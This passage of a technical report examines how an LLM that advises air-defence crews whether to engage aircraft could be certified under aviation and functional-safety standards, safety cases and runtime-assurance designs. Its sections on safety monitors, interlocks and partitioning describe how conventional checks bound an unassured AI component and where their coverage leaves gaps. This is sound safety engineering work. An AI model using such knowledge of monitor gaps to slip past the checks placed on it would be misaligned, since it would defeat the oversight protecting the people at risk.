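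The program would use the LLM for radio reports rather than transponder replies, so the requirement has to change. An engineer can easily write a top-level requirement that the adviser must recommend "hold" when a radio report identifies the aircraft as friendly.

The next step down, to low-level requirements, fails. A low-level requirement would have to tell a programmer how to recognise such a report, for example with a list of phrases and rules for combining them, and nobody can write a good enough list. The FAA describes the same problem for all learned systems. The designer cannot derive requirements that describe the learned function, or show that they cover the level above. In effect, the trained network is its own low-level requirement. The FAA's example is a network with "thousands of weights", and LLMs have billions.

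DO-178C's lower-level steps still work for the *inference program*, the ordinary software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A designer can specify that a function multiplies a matrix by a vector at a stated precision, and a tester can check it on small matrices with known answers. If the output is always one of three words, the number of computing steps has an upper limit, so engineers can estimate the longest time an answer will take. A frozen model also gives the same answer whenever a tester repeats a case. A determined contractor could probably meet the code-level objectives for this program, even at level A.

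But those links extend only to the model's weights. The FAA notes that conventional methods can trace the software to the definition of the learned function, but not to the requirements above it.

Coverage no longer helps to find unintended behaviour either, because a single prompt runs nearly all of the inference program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, says the same is true of a network's neurons. MC/DC does not help, because each neuron in a simple network makes a decision with only one condition, passing on its value if that value is positive and zero otherwise. A single input will usually make this decision come out both ways many times. In conventional software, engineers look for the reason behind a gap in coverage, but here there is never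 a gap to investigate.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that developers train a model on powerful computers, but the aircraft may carry a much smaller computer. To make an LLM fit, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits. This changes the model's function slightly and can change its answer when "hold" and "engage" score almost equally. The European regulator's guidance calls for developers to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. This problem is easier to solve than the previous one. For the adviser, the simplest solution is to run all the safety tests on the compressed version, using the same type of computer that will fly.

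### Whether weights can count as data

One way around the missing requirements would be to treat the inference program as the code and the model's billions of weights as *parameter data*. DO-178C has separate rules for parameter data, which are values in a file that change how a program behaves without changing the program itself. An aircraft maker might use such a file to set a speed limit or switch on an optional function for one customer.

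DO-178C lets a team verify parameter data separately from the program under four conditions. The program must correctly handle any parameter data file that has the defined structure, and it must be robust against files that do not. The team must be able to verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents. The records must allow the team to manage the file separately.

An LLM can meet three of these conditions. Engineers can define the number, order and format of the weights, make the program reject a damaged file, and put the file under configuration control. The LLM fails the condition about behaviour, because the file's contents determine how the model responds to every possible radio report. When any condition isn't met, the team has to verify the program and the data together, so it faces the problem of the missing requirements again.

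The team would also have to verify the file separately, by showing that each value in it is correct according to the high-level requirements. An engineer can explain why the limit in the transponder rule is 10 seconds and not 60. But no requirement determines whether the three-billionth weight should be 0.0173 or 0.0174, and changing it would probably make no visible difference. The underlying reason, according to Delseny and colleagues, is that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how a classical one does. The rules for parameter data assume that instructions determine most of the behaviour.

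ACAS X, the latest family of collision-avoidance systems, relies on large tables of numbers that an optimisation program computed. The FAA lists it among existing uses of machine learning in aviation. Nobody chose those numbers by hand, so human authorship of every value can't be what matters. But each entry applies to a particular encounter, with a certain distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can look it up, recompute it and judge whether the advice makes sense. By contrast, a single weight in an LLM has no meaning by itself, because it contributes to answers about helicopters, airliners and everything else.

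Treating the weights as controlled data is still good practice because it proves that the file on the aircraft is the one the testers used. It does not make the file's contents correct. The industry's committee on machine learning does not treat the weights as mere settings, and holds in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

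### What civil aviation is building for machine learning

None of the civil documents on machine learning binds a military program, but the services already borrow DO-178C and will probably borrow its successors too. Four of them matter most:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, the industry's process standard | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, fixed after training, up to level C | No |
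| NPA 2025-07, the European rule proposal | Comments closed in March; replies still pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning that assists or works with people | No, but a later extension should |
| European concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Reportedly, with limits |
| American roadmap, Version I | In use since 2024, with approvals project by project | Fixed models first, in low-risk functions | No specific route |

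**The process standard** is the closest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

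The draft sets objectives for the data, the training and the finished model, and more of these objectives apply as the possible harm increases. SAE International and EUROCAE call its approach performance-based, meaning that safety is defined as performing within agreed error thresholds. This approach suits a trained model much better than tracing code to requirements does.

An LLM falls outside the first edition because developers usually train it partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers. The committee has left that method for a later edition, and in June 2027 EUROCAE plans to publish its study of what reinforcement learning would require. An LLM's first stage of training is arguably *supervised* learning, in which people supply examples with correct answers, such as pictures with labels. The label in an LLM's case would be the next token. Developers also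 cannot use the standard for functions above level C, which is a second problem for the adviser.

**In Europe**, the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), bases its approach on *learning assurance*. Because nobody can trace the model's behaviour to requirements, developers justify confidence in the learning process instead. They document where the data came from, show that the data represent the conditions of use, and test on independent data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models that learned offline from labelled examples, and will accept none at levels A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

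EASA also asks for *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new cases than on the ones it has seen. The classical limits loosen as models grow more complex, and for a network with billions of weights they usually guarantee nothing useful. A developer can instead calculate a limit from fresh test cases, whatever the model's size, but this is statistical testing, which would take millions of cases to support a claim of one error in a million.

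The agency's rule proposal covers systems that assist people, which would include the adviser's role. But it leaves the adviser's technology, generative AI, to a future extension, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Ryan also describes a contest at the agency's September conference, though being a finalist did not amount to approval. One of the ten finalists was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, and its maker, like the adviser's, stresses that a person decides.

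It is less clear what Europe's newest guidance allows. EASA's 2024 concept paper classed LLMs as hybrid AI and left them to later issues. EASA's announcement of proposed Issue 03 (2026) does not mention them. However, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned personal essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that the issue brings LLMs into scope and allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality. If that is right, Issue 03 would help with minor functions but probably not with a level A adviser.

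The essay also describes the agency's substitute for traceability. The developer declares the *operational domain*, the conditions the system can handle, and shows that each output occurred within it. For a network that reads altitude and speed, the domain is a set of numerical ranges. For radio reports, a program could declare the language, the maximum length and the units that may send them, but a strange phrase from an approved unit would still be inside the domain.

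The US FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for models that stay fixed in service, because they require systems to perform their intended function safely and do not prescribe a technology. But it considers its existing software guidance inadequate for these models. Until better guidance exists, the FAA settles what evidence each project needs in an *issue paper*, which records what the applicant and the agency have agreed. It wants to begin with low-risk functions. The roadmap warns that AI-generated content can be false, but the warning comes in a discussion of AI as an aid to engineering work.

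Research also lags behind the technology. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates methods for verifying learned systems in aircraft and reports that it is still unclear how to certify them with confidence. It was published in June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024.

### A small network with an agreed route

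The American approach has produced at least one agreement, between Collins Aerospace and the FAA, on the evidence for a neural network. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm can compute this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company and the FAA reached the agreement.

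Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended operating conditions, the origin of the training data, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. After discussions, the FAA approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the regulations. The issue paper applies to several of the agency's equipment standards, so it may be useful for more than one product.

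Collins deliberately chose a level D function, to which 26 objectives apply instead of the 71 at level A. None of the 26 concerns low-level requirements or structural coverage. The case therefore shows how a developer can present data and test results to a regulator, but not how to replace the 45 objectives that level A adds, which would also apply to the adviser.

The network also stood in for a conventional algorithm, so engineers can use that algorithm to generate as many cases as they like and measure how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. No algorithm can take a real radio report and return the right recommendation to compare with the adviser's, and if one existed, the program would install it instead of the LLM. A simulator can provide correct answers only for the cases it generates.

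Small networks also allow a kind of proof that could support a higher level. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers as input, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and scores five possible manoeuvres.

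Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have. One was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the safe side of a fixed limit. For each property, a solver searched the stated input ranges for a combination of values that would break it. If the solver can show that none exists, the property holds for every combination in those ranges, including those no tester tried. The solver proved several of the ten, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on some.

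This is much stronger evidence than a run of successful tests, and it would be very welcome for the adviser, but size is one obstacle. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. An LLM with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, has about half a million times as many as one of these networks, and the solver already had trouble checking some properties of those smaller networks.

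Even a faster solver would need an exact definition of the inputs to check. "Farther than 10 kilometres and slower than 100 knots" defines an exact set, so a computer can search all of it. To prove that the LLM correctly handles "any radio report that a soldier would take to mean a friendly helicopter", somebody would first have to define that set of reports, and that definition is the low-level requirement that nobody could write.

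## Meeting IEC 61508 or arguing a safety case

IEC 61508 is the usual counterpart to DO-178C for equipment on the ground, and it prescribes techniques for building safety-critical software. British defence instead asks the developer for a *safety case*, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and accepts any kind of evidence that supports the argument.

### The four integrity levels

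Under IEC 61508, a *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises, and its safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often it may fail. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives this limit in failures per demand if the equipment needs the function less than once a year, and in dangerous failures per hour if it needs the function more often or all the time.

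| Level | Rarely needed: one failure in | Often or always needed: one dangerous failure in | Loosest limit for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 23 million recommendations |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 2.3 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 230,000 |
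| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 demands | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 23,000 |

A fire-control interlock would normally be rated on the first scale. Suppose each battery's crew wrongly orders an engagement once every ten years, and the interlock fails to stop one in 200 of those orders, a failure rate within SIL 2. Each battery would then have one mishap every 2,000 years, and the fleet of 50 batteries would have one every 40 years.

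If the program counted the air-defence adviser's "hold" as a safety function, the hourly limits would apply, because the adviser receives 2,000 requests a year. The last column converts them into limits per recommendation. A model that wrongly recommends "engage" once in a million times would fall within the SIL 2 band. SIL 1 would allow nearly one dangerous error per battery in ten years, or about 44 across the fleet.

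### Why a low error rate does not earn a level

Lundteigen warns that these figures do not cover every type of failure. They work best for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 instead prescribes techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing the software, and a developer has to satisfy both sets of requirements.

An LLM's wrong answer does not fit neatly into either of IEC 61508's failure categories, systematic and random hardware. When a frozen model misreads "rotary, no squawk, heading home", the failure is systematic. But such phrases turn up unpredictably in radio traffic, so the errors also occur at a measurable rate, much like random hardware failures.

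The resemblance to hardware is misleading because installing a second unit, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, doesn't help when both units run the same frozen model. If two computers each fail independently once in 1,000 times, they fail together only once in a million. Two copies of the same model misread the same reports, so they still fail together once in 1,000 times. Two different models would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, which the program would have to measure.

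The prescribed techniques fit no better, because they assume a written specification, which the LLM's learned behaviour lacks.

Safety engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when many of them opposed replacing relays with programmable controllers because software was harder to understand and its faults could stay hidden for years. Lundteigen describes how industry worked from the 1990s on ways to use the new technology safely, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. This is some reason to expect that methods for AI will come too. But reviewers cannot read an LLM's weights the way they could always read a controller's program.

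### What the technique tables say about AI

Experts disagree about whether the current edition of IEC 61508 bans AI. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's Analog Devices blog post, reports that the software tables rate AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and make no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The relevant row, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower than either reading suggests. It rates AI as a way of correcting faults in a system and does not directly address AI that performs the safety function.

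Lundteigen's better argument is that it is hard for AI to provide properties the standard calls for in safety software: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Freezing the adviser's model helps only with predictability, and only partly, because nobody can predict how the model will answer a new report without running it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, goes through IEC 61508's tables of techniques row by row. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Many techniques carry over to AI easily, including interface testing, configuration management and fault tree analysis. Coding standards suit the software libraries that run a model, but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Formal proof works only for parts of the code.

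*Probabilistic testing* is one of the accepted techniques, and it requires a target probability and a systematically specified set of test cases. The adviser's simulated trials would therefore count as evidence under IEC 61508, but as only one of dozens of techniques.

### Whether a frozen model could be "proven in use"

Developers can sometimes substitute a record of successful operation for evidence of how they built a product. Lundteigen notes that most industry-specific versions of the standard accept products with either a certificate or documented evidence of proven use. The record is convincing only if it covers the same version of the product, used in similar conditions, and if users reliably noticed failures.

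A frozen model meets the first condition better than most software does. Under the second, a commercial model's wide use does not count as evidence, because years of drafting emails do not show how well it would interpret radio reports about helicopters.

The program could build a relevant record by running the adviser in all 50 batteries without showing its output to the crews. Investigators could later identify each aircraft and check the recommendations. At 95% confidence, the fleet would need about eight months without a dangerous error to support SIL 1, seven years for SIL 2 and 68 years for SIL 3. The vendor would probably replace the model several times within seven years, and a peacetime record would be weak evidence of how the adviser would perform on the first night of a war. Proven use could therefore plausibly support SIL 1 in peacetime conditions, but not the higher levels.

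### The documents meant to fill the gap

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The *technology class* depends on whether engineers know how to assure the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The *usage level* depends on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
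|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostic tools |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two |

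Components of one product can belong to different classes. The program that runs an LLM belongs in class I, whereas under TR 5469, deep learning models are expected to be in class II or III. An LLM that interprets free text is hard to place in any class but III, because nobody can define all the reports it has to handle or show that any set of methods is sufficient. Class III has no recognised route at levels A to C. At level D the class does not matter, because conventional safeguards provide all the protection.

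*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) takes the level D route. Its AI shows operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, while an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function.

The air-defence program could try the same argument, with the interlock in place of the shutdown system. The argument would fail for a helicopter with a broken transponder, because the interlock does not protect it and the LLM can still influence whether the crew fires. The program would have to show that every hazard has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the LLM. Any hazard without one would leave the adviser at level C or higher.

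TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements for developers to use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from DIN, the German standards body. The series was still in development in October 2026. Comments on the part with worked examples had closed on 11 April, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Generative models are therefore in scope, but this does not show that one could meet the requirements.

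The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the 2025 draft of its scope, in which the standard applies to class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II. For class III, a SIL can apply only to the hardware that the software runs on. If the final text keeps this wording, a contractor could obtain a SIL for the computer that runs the adviser but not for the adviser's recommendations. A buyer should therefore ask what any SIL certificate for an "AI system" covers.

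Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that they use it with two older standards. One covers faults, and the other covers *functional insufficiencies*, where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The idea of functional insufficiencies fits an LLM well. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 derives the AI's safety requirements partly from a definition of its possible inputs and partly from insufficiencies that people find in operation. The adviser's possible inputs would be hard to define.

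In March 2026, ISO registered a proposal for a series of standards titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The proposed scope covers AI technology in general, which would include generative models, but only in series-production road vehicles.

So none of these documents yet gives developers a way to put an LLM inside a safety function. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024), funded by Britain's defence research laboratory, concludes that developers will need "alternative safety arguments" to close the gap between AI and conventional good practice.

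### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) already calls for a safety case in Defence Standard 00-056, which covers the safety management of whole systems. Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts. The MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) adds rules for AI and describes 00-055 as the primary standard for software. The only AI technique 00-055 addresses so far is machine learning, which includes LLMs.

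JSP 936, which mentions LLMs by name, applies to AI in decision-support tools but not to common office assistants whose output carries low risk. The ministry warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. Where AI gives an operator advice, the developer should therefore identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from. For the adviser, the developer would find that the operator's copy of the airspace order comes from the same place as the LLM's. The ministry also requires the developer to account for the AI's influence on decisions in the risk analysis.

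Developers who cannot comply with a requirement in JSP 936 may tailor it, but they must assess and manage the additional risk.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has the clearest official position on evidence. Its first notice on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), called AI "inherently non-deterministic" and said that specific standards would follow. In October 2025, its second notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), dropped that description. It treats AI as "conceptually the same" as any other way of developing a system, in that approval depends on having enough evidence of the right types.

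The regulator accepts that AI differs from ordinary software in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. Testing an AI in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, as it is for complex conventional software, and testing cannot replace sound development. Designers should therefore reduce the AI's criticality as far as practicable, for example by using conventional monitors to limit what the whole system can do. They should also acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously, mitigate the effects, and include the uncertainty in the safety case.

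The regulator suggests that when AI takes over a job from people or older software, it may be enough to show performance "globally at least equivalent" to the existing target, provided that target is still acceptable. This could make the safety case for the adviser much easier to argue. If crews without an LLM misjudge one friendly aircraft in 10,000, about 30,000 error-free trials would show that the LLM is no worse. But someone would first have to measure how often crews make that mistake.

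The notice is guidance for aircraft and air traffic equipment, so it would not bind a ground-based air-defence battery, but its principles would suit the adviser better than the technique tables in IEC 61508.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The regulator lists several sources of guidance, including AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. For part of the argument, each stage has a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

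Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram with a claim at the top, such as "the LLM's contribution to engagements of friendly aircraft is acceptably low". They break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they state their assumptions. The notation has a symbol for an *undeveloped* claim, one that still needs support.

Here is how the adviser would fare, assuming that the program buys a commercial LLM and trains it further on its own examples:

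| Stage | Claim | Available evidence | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The LLM's safety requirements fit its role in the battery | Hazard record, control structure, list of safeguards | Little |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the LLM capture those for the system | A maximum rate of wrong "engage" recommendations on defined cases | That the cases cover what soldiers will actually say |
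| 3. Data | The data suit the requirements | The program's own training examples and secret test cases | **Any claim about the vendor's training data** |
| 4. Learning | The training process leads to a model that meets the requirements | Records of the program's additional training | **Any claim about the vendor's training process** |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on inputs it has not seen | Simulated trials, deliberate searches for failures | That errors are very rare, or that an enemy cannot trigger them |
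| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the command post | Silent running in the batteries, trials with crews | Performance in war |

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and say that generative models are not their primary concern. Their worked example is a road sign detector for a self-driving car. Its developers write the safety requirements first, then collect and label images to match. If the detector fails a test, they can gather more images and retrain it.

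If the program buys an LLM, the vendor will have done most of stages 3 and 4 before anyone thought of the adviser. The program can add examples of radio reports, but it cannot rebuild the model around its requirements. The two claims in bold would stay undeveloped unless the vendor shared its records. Even then, the records would describe training for general usefulness rather than for the adviser's requirements.

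The program could leave these claims undeveloped and base its argument on testing and on safeguards outside the LLM. A safety case allows this, but the technique tables in IEC 61508 have no equivalent option. The deciding official would also see what the argument lacks.

### The dispute over safety cases

Paterson and colleagues argue that safety cases suit new technologies because, with no established practice to follow, developers have to explain why their methods are sufficient. They point out that industry turned to safety cases for the same reason when software first spread quickly into safety-related systems.

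Critics reply that a team arguing that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Leveson, who developed STPA, has long made this objection. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

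An LLM makes this temptation worse because a team can run a million easy cases overnight and fill a safety case with impressive percentages. The guidance is also new. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network that publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems, says that its objectives are not yet "proven through use" and have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

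But prescriptive standards do not prevent self-deception either. A contractor can meet a requirement by reporting nearly 100% statement coverage for an LLM while learning almost nothing about the model. Under a safety case, a reviewer can at least ask what claim the coverage figure supports.

The objection is a better reason to change how teams prepare safety cases than to abandon them. The Military Aviation Authority already asks developers to monitor for "counter-evidence" of safety once a system is in use. The air-defence program could start looking earlier by paying a separate team to argue that the adviser is unsafe and giving it the same access to the model. The program could also record before testing which results would defeat the main claim, so that nobody can later dismiss a wrong "engage" as an unrealistic case.

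## Limiting what the model's output can cause

Engineers who cannot show that the LLM is always right can still limit the effects of its errors. The Department of Defense ranks the ways of doing this from most to least effective, and a program should use a lower-ranked measure only when the higher-ranked ones are not feasible or not enough. The program has to estimate how far each candidate measure would reduce the risk and enter the estimate in the hazard record.

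### The order of preference

| Rank | Kind of measure | For the air-defence adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Remove "engage" from the LLM's possible outputs |
| 2 | Change the design so that the mishap is rarer or less severe | Narrow the LLM's role, for example to reading radio reports; restrict its output to fixed words |
| 3 | Add engineered features that interrupt the mishap | Fire-control interlock; rule-based checks on each recommendation |
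| 4 | Add warning devices | An alert that the airspace order has expired or that transponder data are missing |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Human review, operator training, a label reading "AI-generated" |

Human review belongs in the last row because, although the confirmation button is hardware, the protection comes from a person following an instruction to check. For Catastrophic and Critical mishaps, the department writes that relying on this row alone "should be avoided". The adviser as first described relies on this row alone, since its only protection is an operator who reads the recommendation and decides. The department's wording is not a ban, but the program would have to explain why no measure from a higher row was feasible.

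A standing instruction such as "never recommend engaging a friendly aircraft" is harder to place in the table because it resembles a second-row design change but works only as well as the LLM has learned to follow it. The program should therefore claim no more risk reduction than its tests have measured.

The measure in the first row limits the adviser to displaying "hold" or "identify further", so it cannot recommend shooting down a friendly helicopter, whatever the radio report contains. This removes the most dangerous output, and no one has to estimate how often it would occur. The crew can still engage on its own judgement. Some risk remains, because operators may come to treat the absence of a "hold" as permission to fire.

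### Bounding a component that nobody can assure

If the program keeps "engage", the next best protection is usually an engineered feature, and aviation has a standard design for one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes how to use a component that nobody developed to aviation standards, such as a commercial product or a machine-learning model. ASTM is an American standards body, and it wrote the practice for drones but allows for wider use. Conventionally built parts surround the unassured component:

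- An *input manager* checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values.
- A *safety monitor* watches the component's output, the behaviour of the whole system, or both.
- A *recovery function* provides a simpler output that keeps the system safe.
- A *switch* passes on the component's output until the monitor orders it to use the recovery function.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance works this way. The unassured component is the pilot, because a licensed pilot can still be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot flies until the monitor calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a calculation that doesn't depend on why the pilot is flying toward it. An autopilot then pulls up and returns control once the flight path is clear.

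A fire-control interlock can limit the air-defence crew's actions in the same way. It checks the order to fire, so it catches a wrong engagement whether the mistake came from the LLM, the operator or both.

The monitor has to act before the system crosses the limit, so designers set a trigger threshold with a margin. Suppose no missile may hit anything within 10 km of an airport. If an aircraft flies towards the airport at 250 metres per second and the missile takes 20 seconds to reach it, the aircraft covers 5 km in that time, so the interlock has to block any launch when the aircraft is within 15 km of the airport.

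Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor must meet the assurance level the component would have needed without a monitor. For the adviser, that is the strictest level. A second LLM that checks the first cannot meet it, but an interlock with a few conditions can, because engineers can trace and test every line.

Holding fire is the obvious recovery function, but it is less safe than pulling up. Holding fire protects a friendly aircraft, but exposes whatever the battery is defending if the aircraft is hostile. An interlock that often blocks justified engagements will also tempt crews to switch it off. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate for similar reasons.

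### What the monitor can recognise

The design works only where the monitor can recognise a bad output and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM expresses this as a formula. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of situations in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those in which each recovery function keeps the system safe, then

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

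A situation is covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work in it. Designers must not use the system in situations that are not covered.

Speed limits and no-fire zones are easy to check, because a few lines of code can compare a measured value with a fixed limit. Ordinary code can also check some of the LLM's claims. If the LLM has to cite a paragraph of the airspace order, a program can confirm that the paragraph exists and is in force today. This catches invented exceptions and expired orders, but not a real paragraph that the LLM has misinterpreted.

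"Is this aircraft hostile?" is a different kind of question, because no sensor measures hostility. Any conventional monitor that could answer it reliably would make a better adviser than the LLM. The program can only build monitors for particular signs that an aircraft is friendly, such as a transponder reply or a position inside a friendly corridor:

| Friendly aircraft | Transponder interlock | Corridor block | Protection left |
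|---|---|---|---|
| Replying, inside a corridor | Stops the engagement | Stops the engagement | Both |
| Replying, outside any corridor | Stops the engagement | No effect | Interlock |
| Silent, inside a corridor | No effect | Stops the engagement | Corridor block |
| Silent, outside any corridor | No effect | No effect | Operator only |

The fourth row is the gap in coverage. The program cannot close it by excluding silent friendly aircraft, because neither monitor can tell them from silent hostile ones. It would have to exclude every silent aircraft outside a corridor, which probably includes most of the aircraft the battery is meant to shoot down. It would be more practical to forbid the LLM to recommend "engage" for these aircraft and leave them to the crew. In most real engagements, the LLM could then recommend only "hold" or "identify further".

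### Partitioning

A monitor is no use if the component it watches can disable it. *Partitioning* gives each program on a shared computer its own memory and share of processor time, so that programs can't damage each other. If the LLM's program crashes, hangs or tries to write to the wrong address, the interlock keeps running. ASTM lists partitioning among its best practices. Running the interlock on a separate computer gives stronger protection but adds weight and expense.

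The U.S. Air Force applies the same principle to whole aircraft. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) presents a shared design for mission computers in which software updates do not affect airworthiness because "flight/safety is isolated from mission systems". A companion design separates the software that directs a drone's mission from the drone itself. Teams can therefore change mission software quickly, and could include an LLM in it without having to review the safety evidence for the flight controls again.

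This isolation protects the aircraft that carries the LLM, but it does not keep the aircraft on its radar from being wrongly targeted. A targeting aid is mission software, and its worst error is a wrong "engage" message sent through a channel designed to carry such messages. Partitioning does not block the error because "engage" is a valid message for that channel.

### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

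The remaining safeguard is the operator, and programs have a strong incentive to rely on it. Nagy and Miller (2021) explain in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that adding human involvement to a weapon function lowers its criticality rating, which avoids a code check that is impractical for a learned model. But a lower rating does not show that the operator will notice errors, so the program has to validate human review like any other measure.

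The experiment closest to the adviser's task is in *What is Human in Judgment*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026). They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%.

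The cadets' figure is encouraging but probably too low for a command post. It comes only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. It also counts only people who changed their answer, so it misses operators who accept a wrong recommendation because they had already made the same mistake. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so a safety approval might make crews more trusting.

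Another military study found distrust rather than deference. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests, but it compares approval rates for two sources, so it does not show what share of wrong recommendations people would stop.

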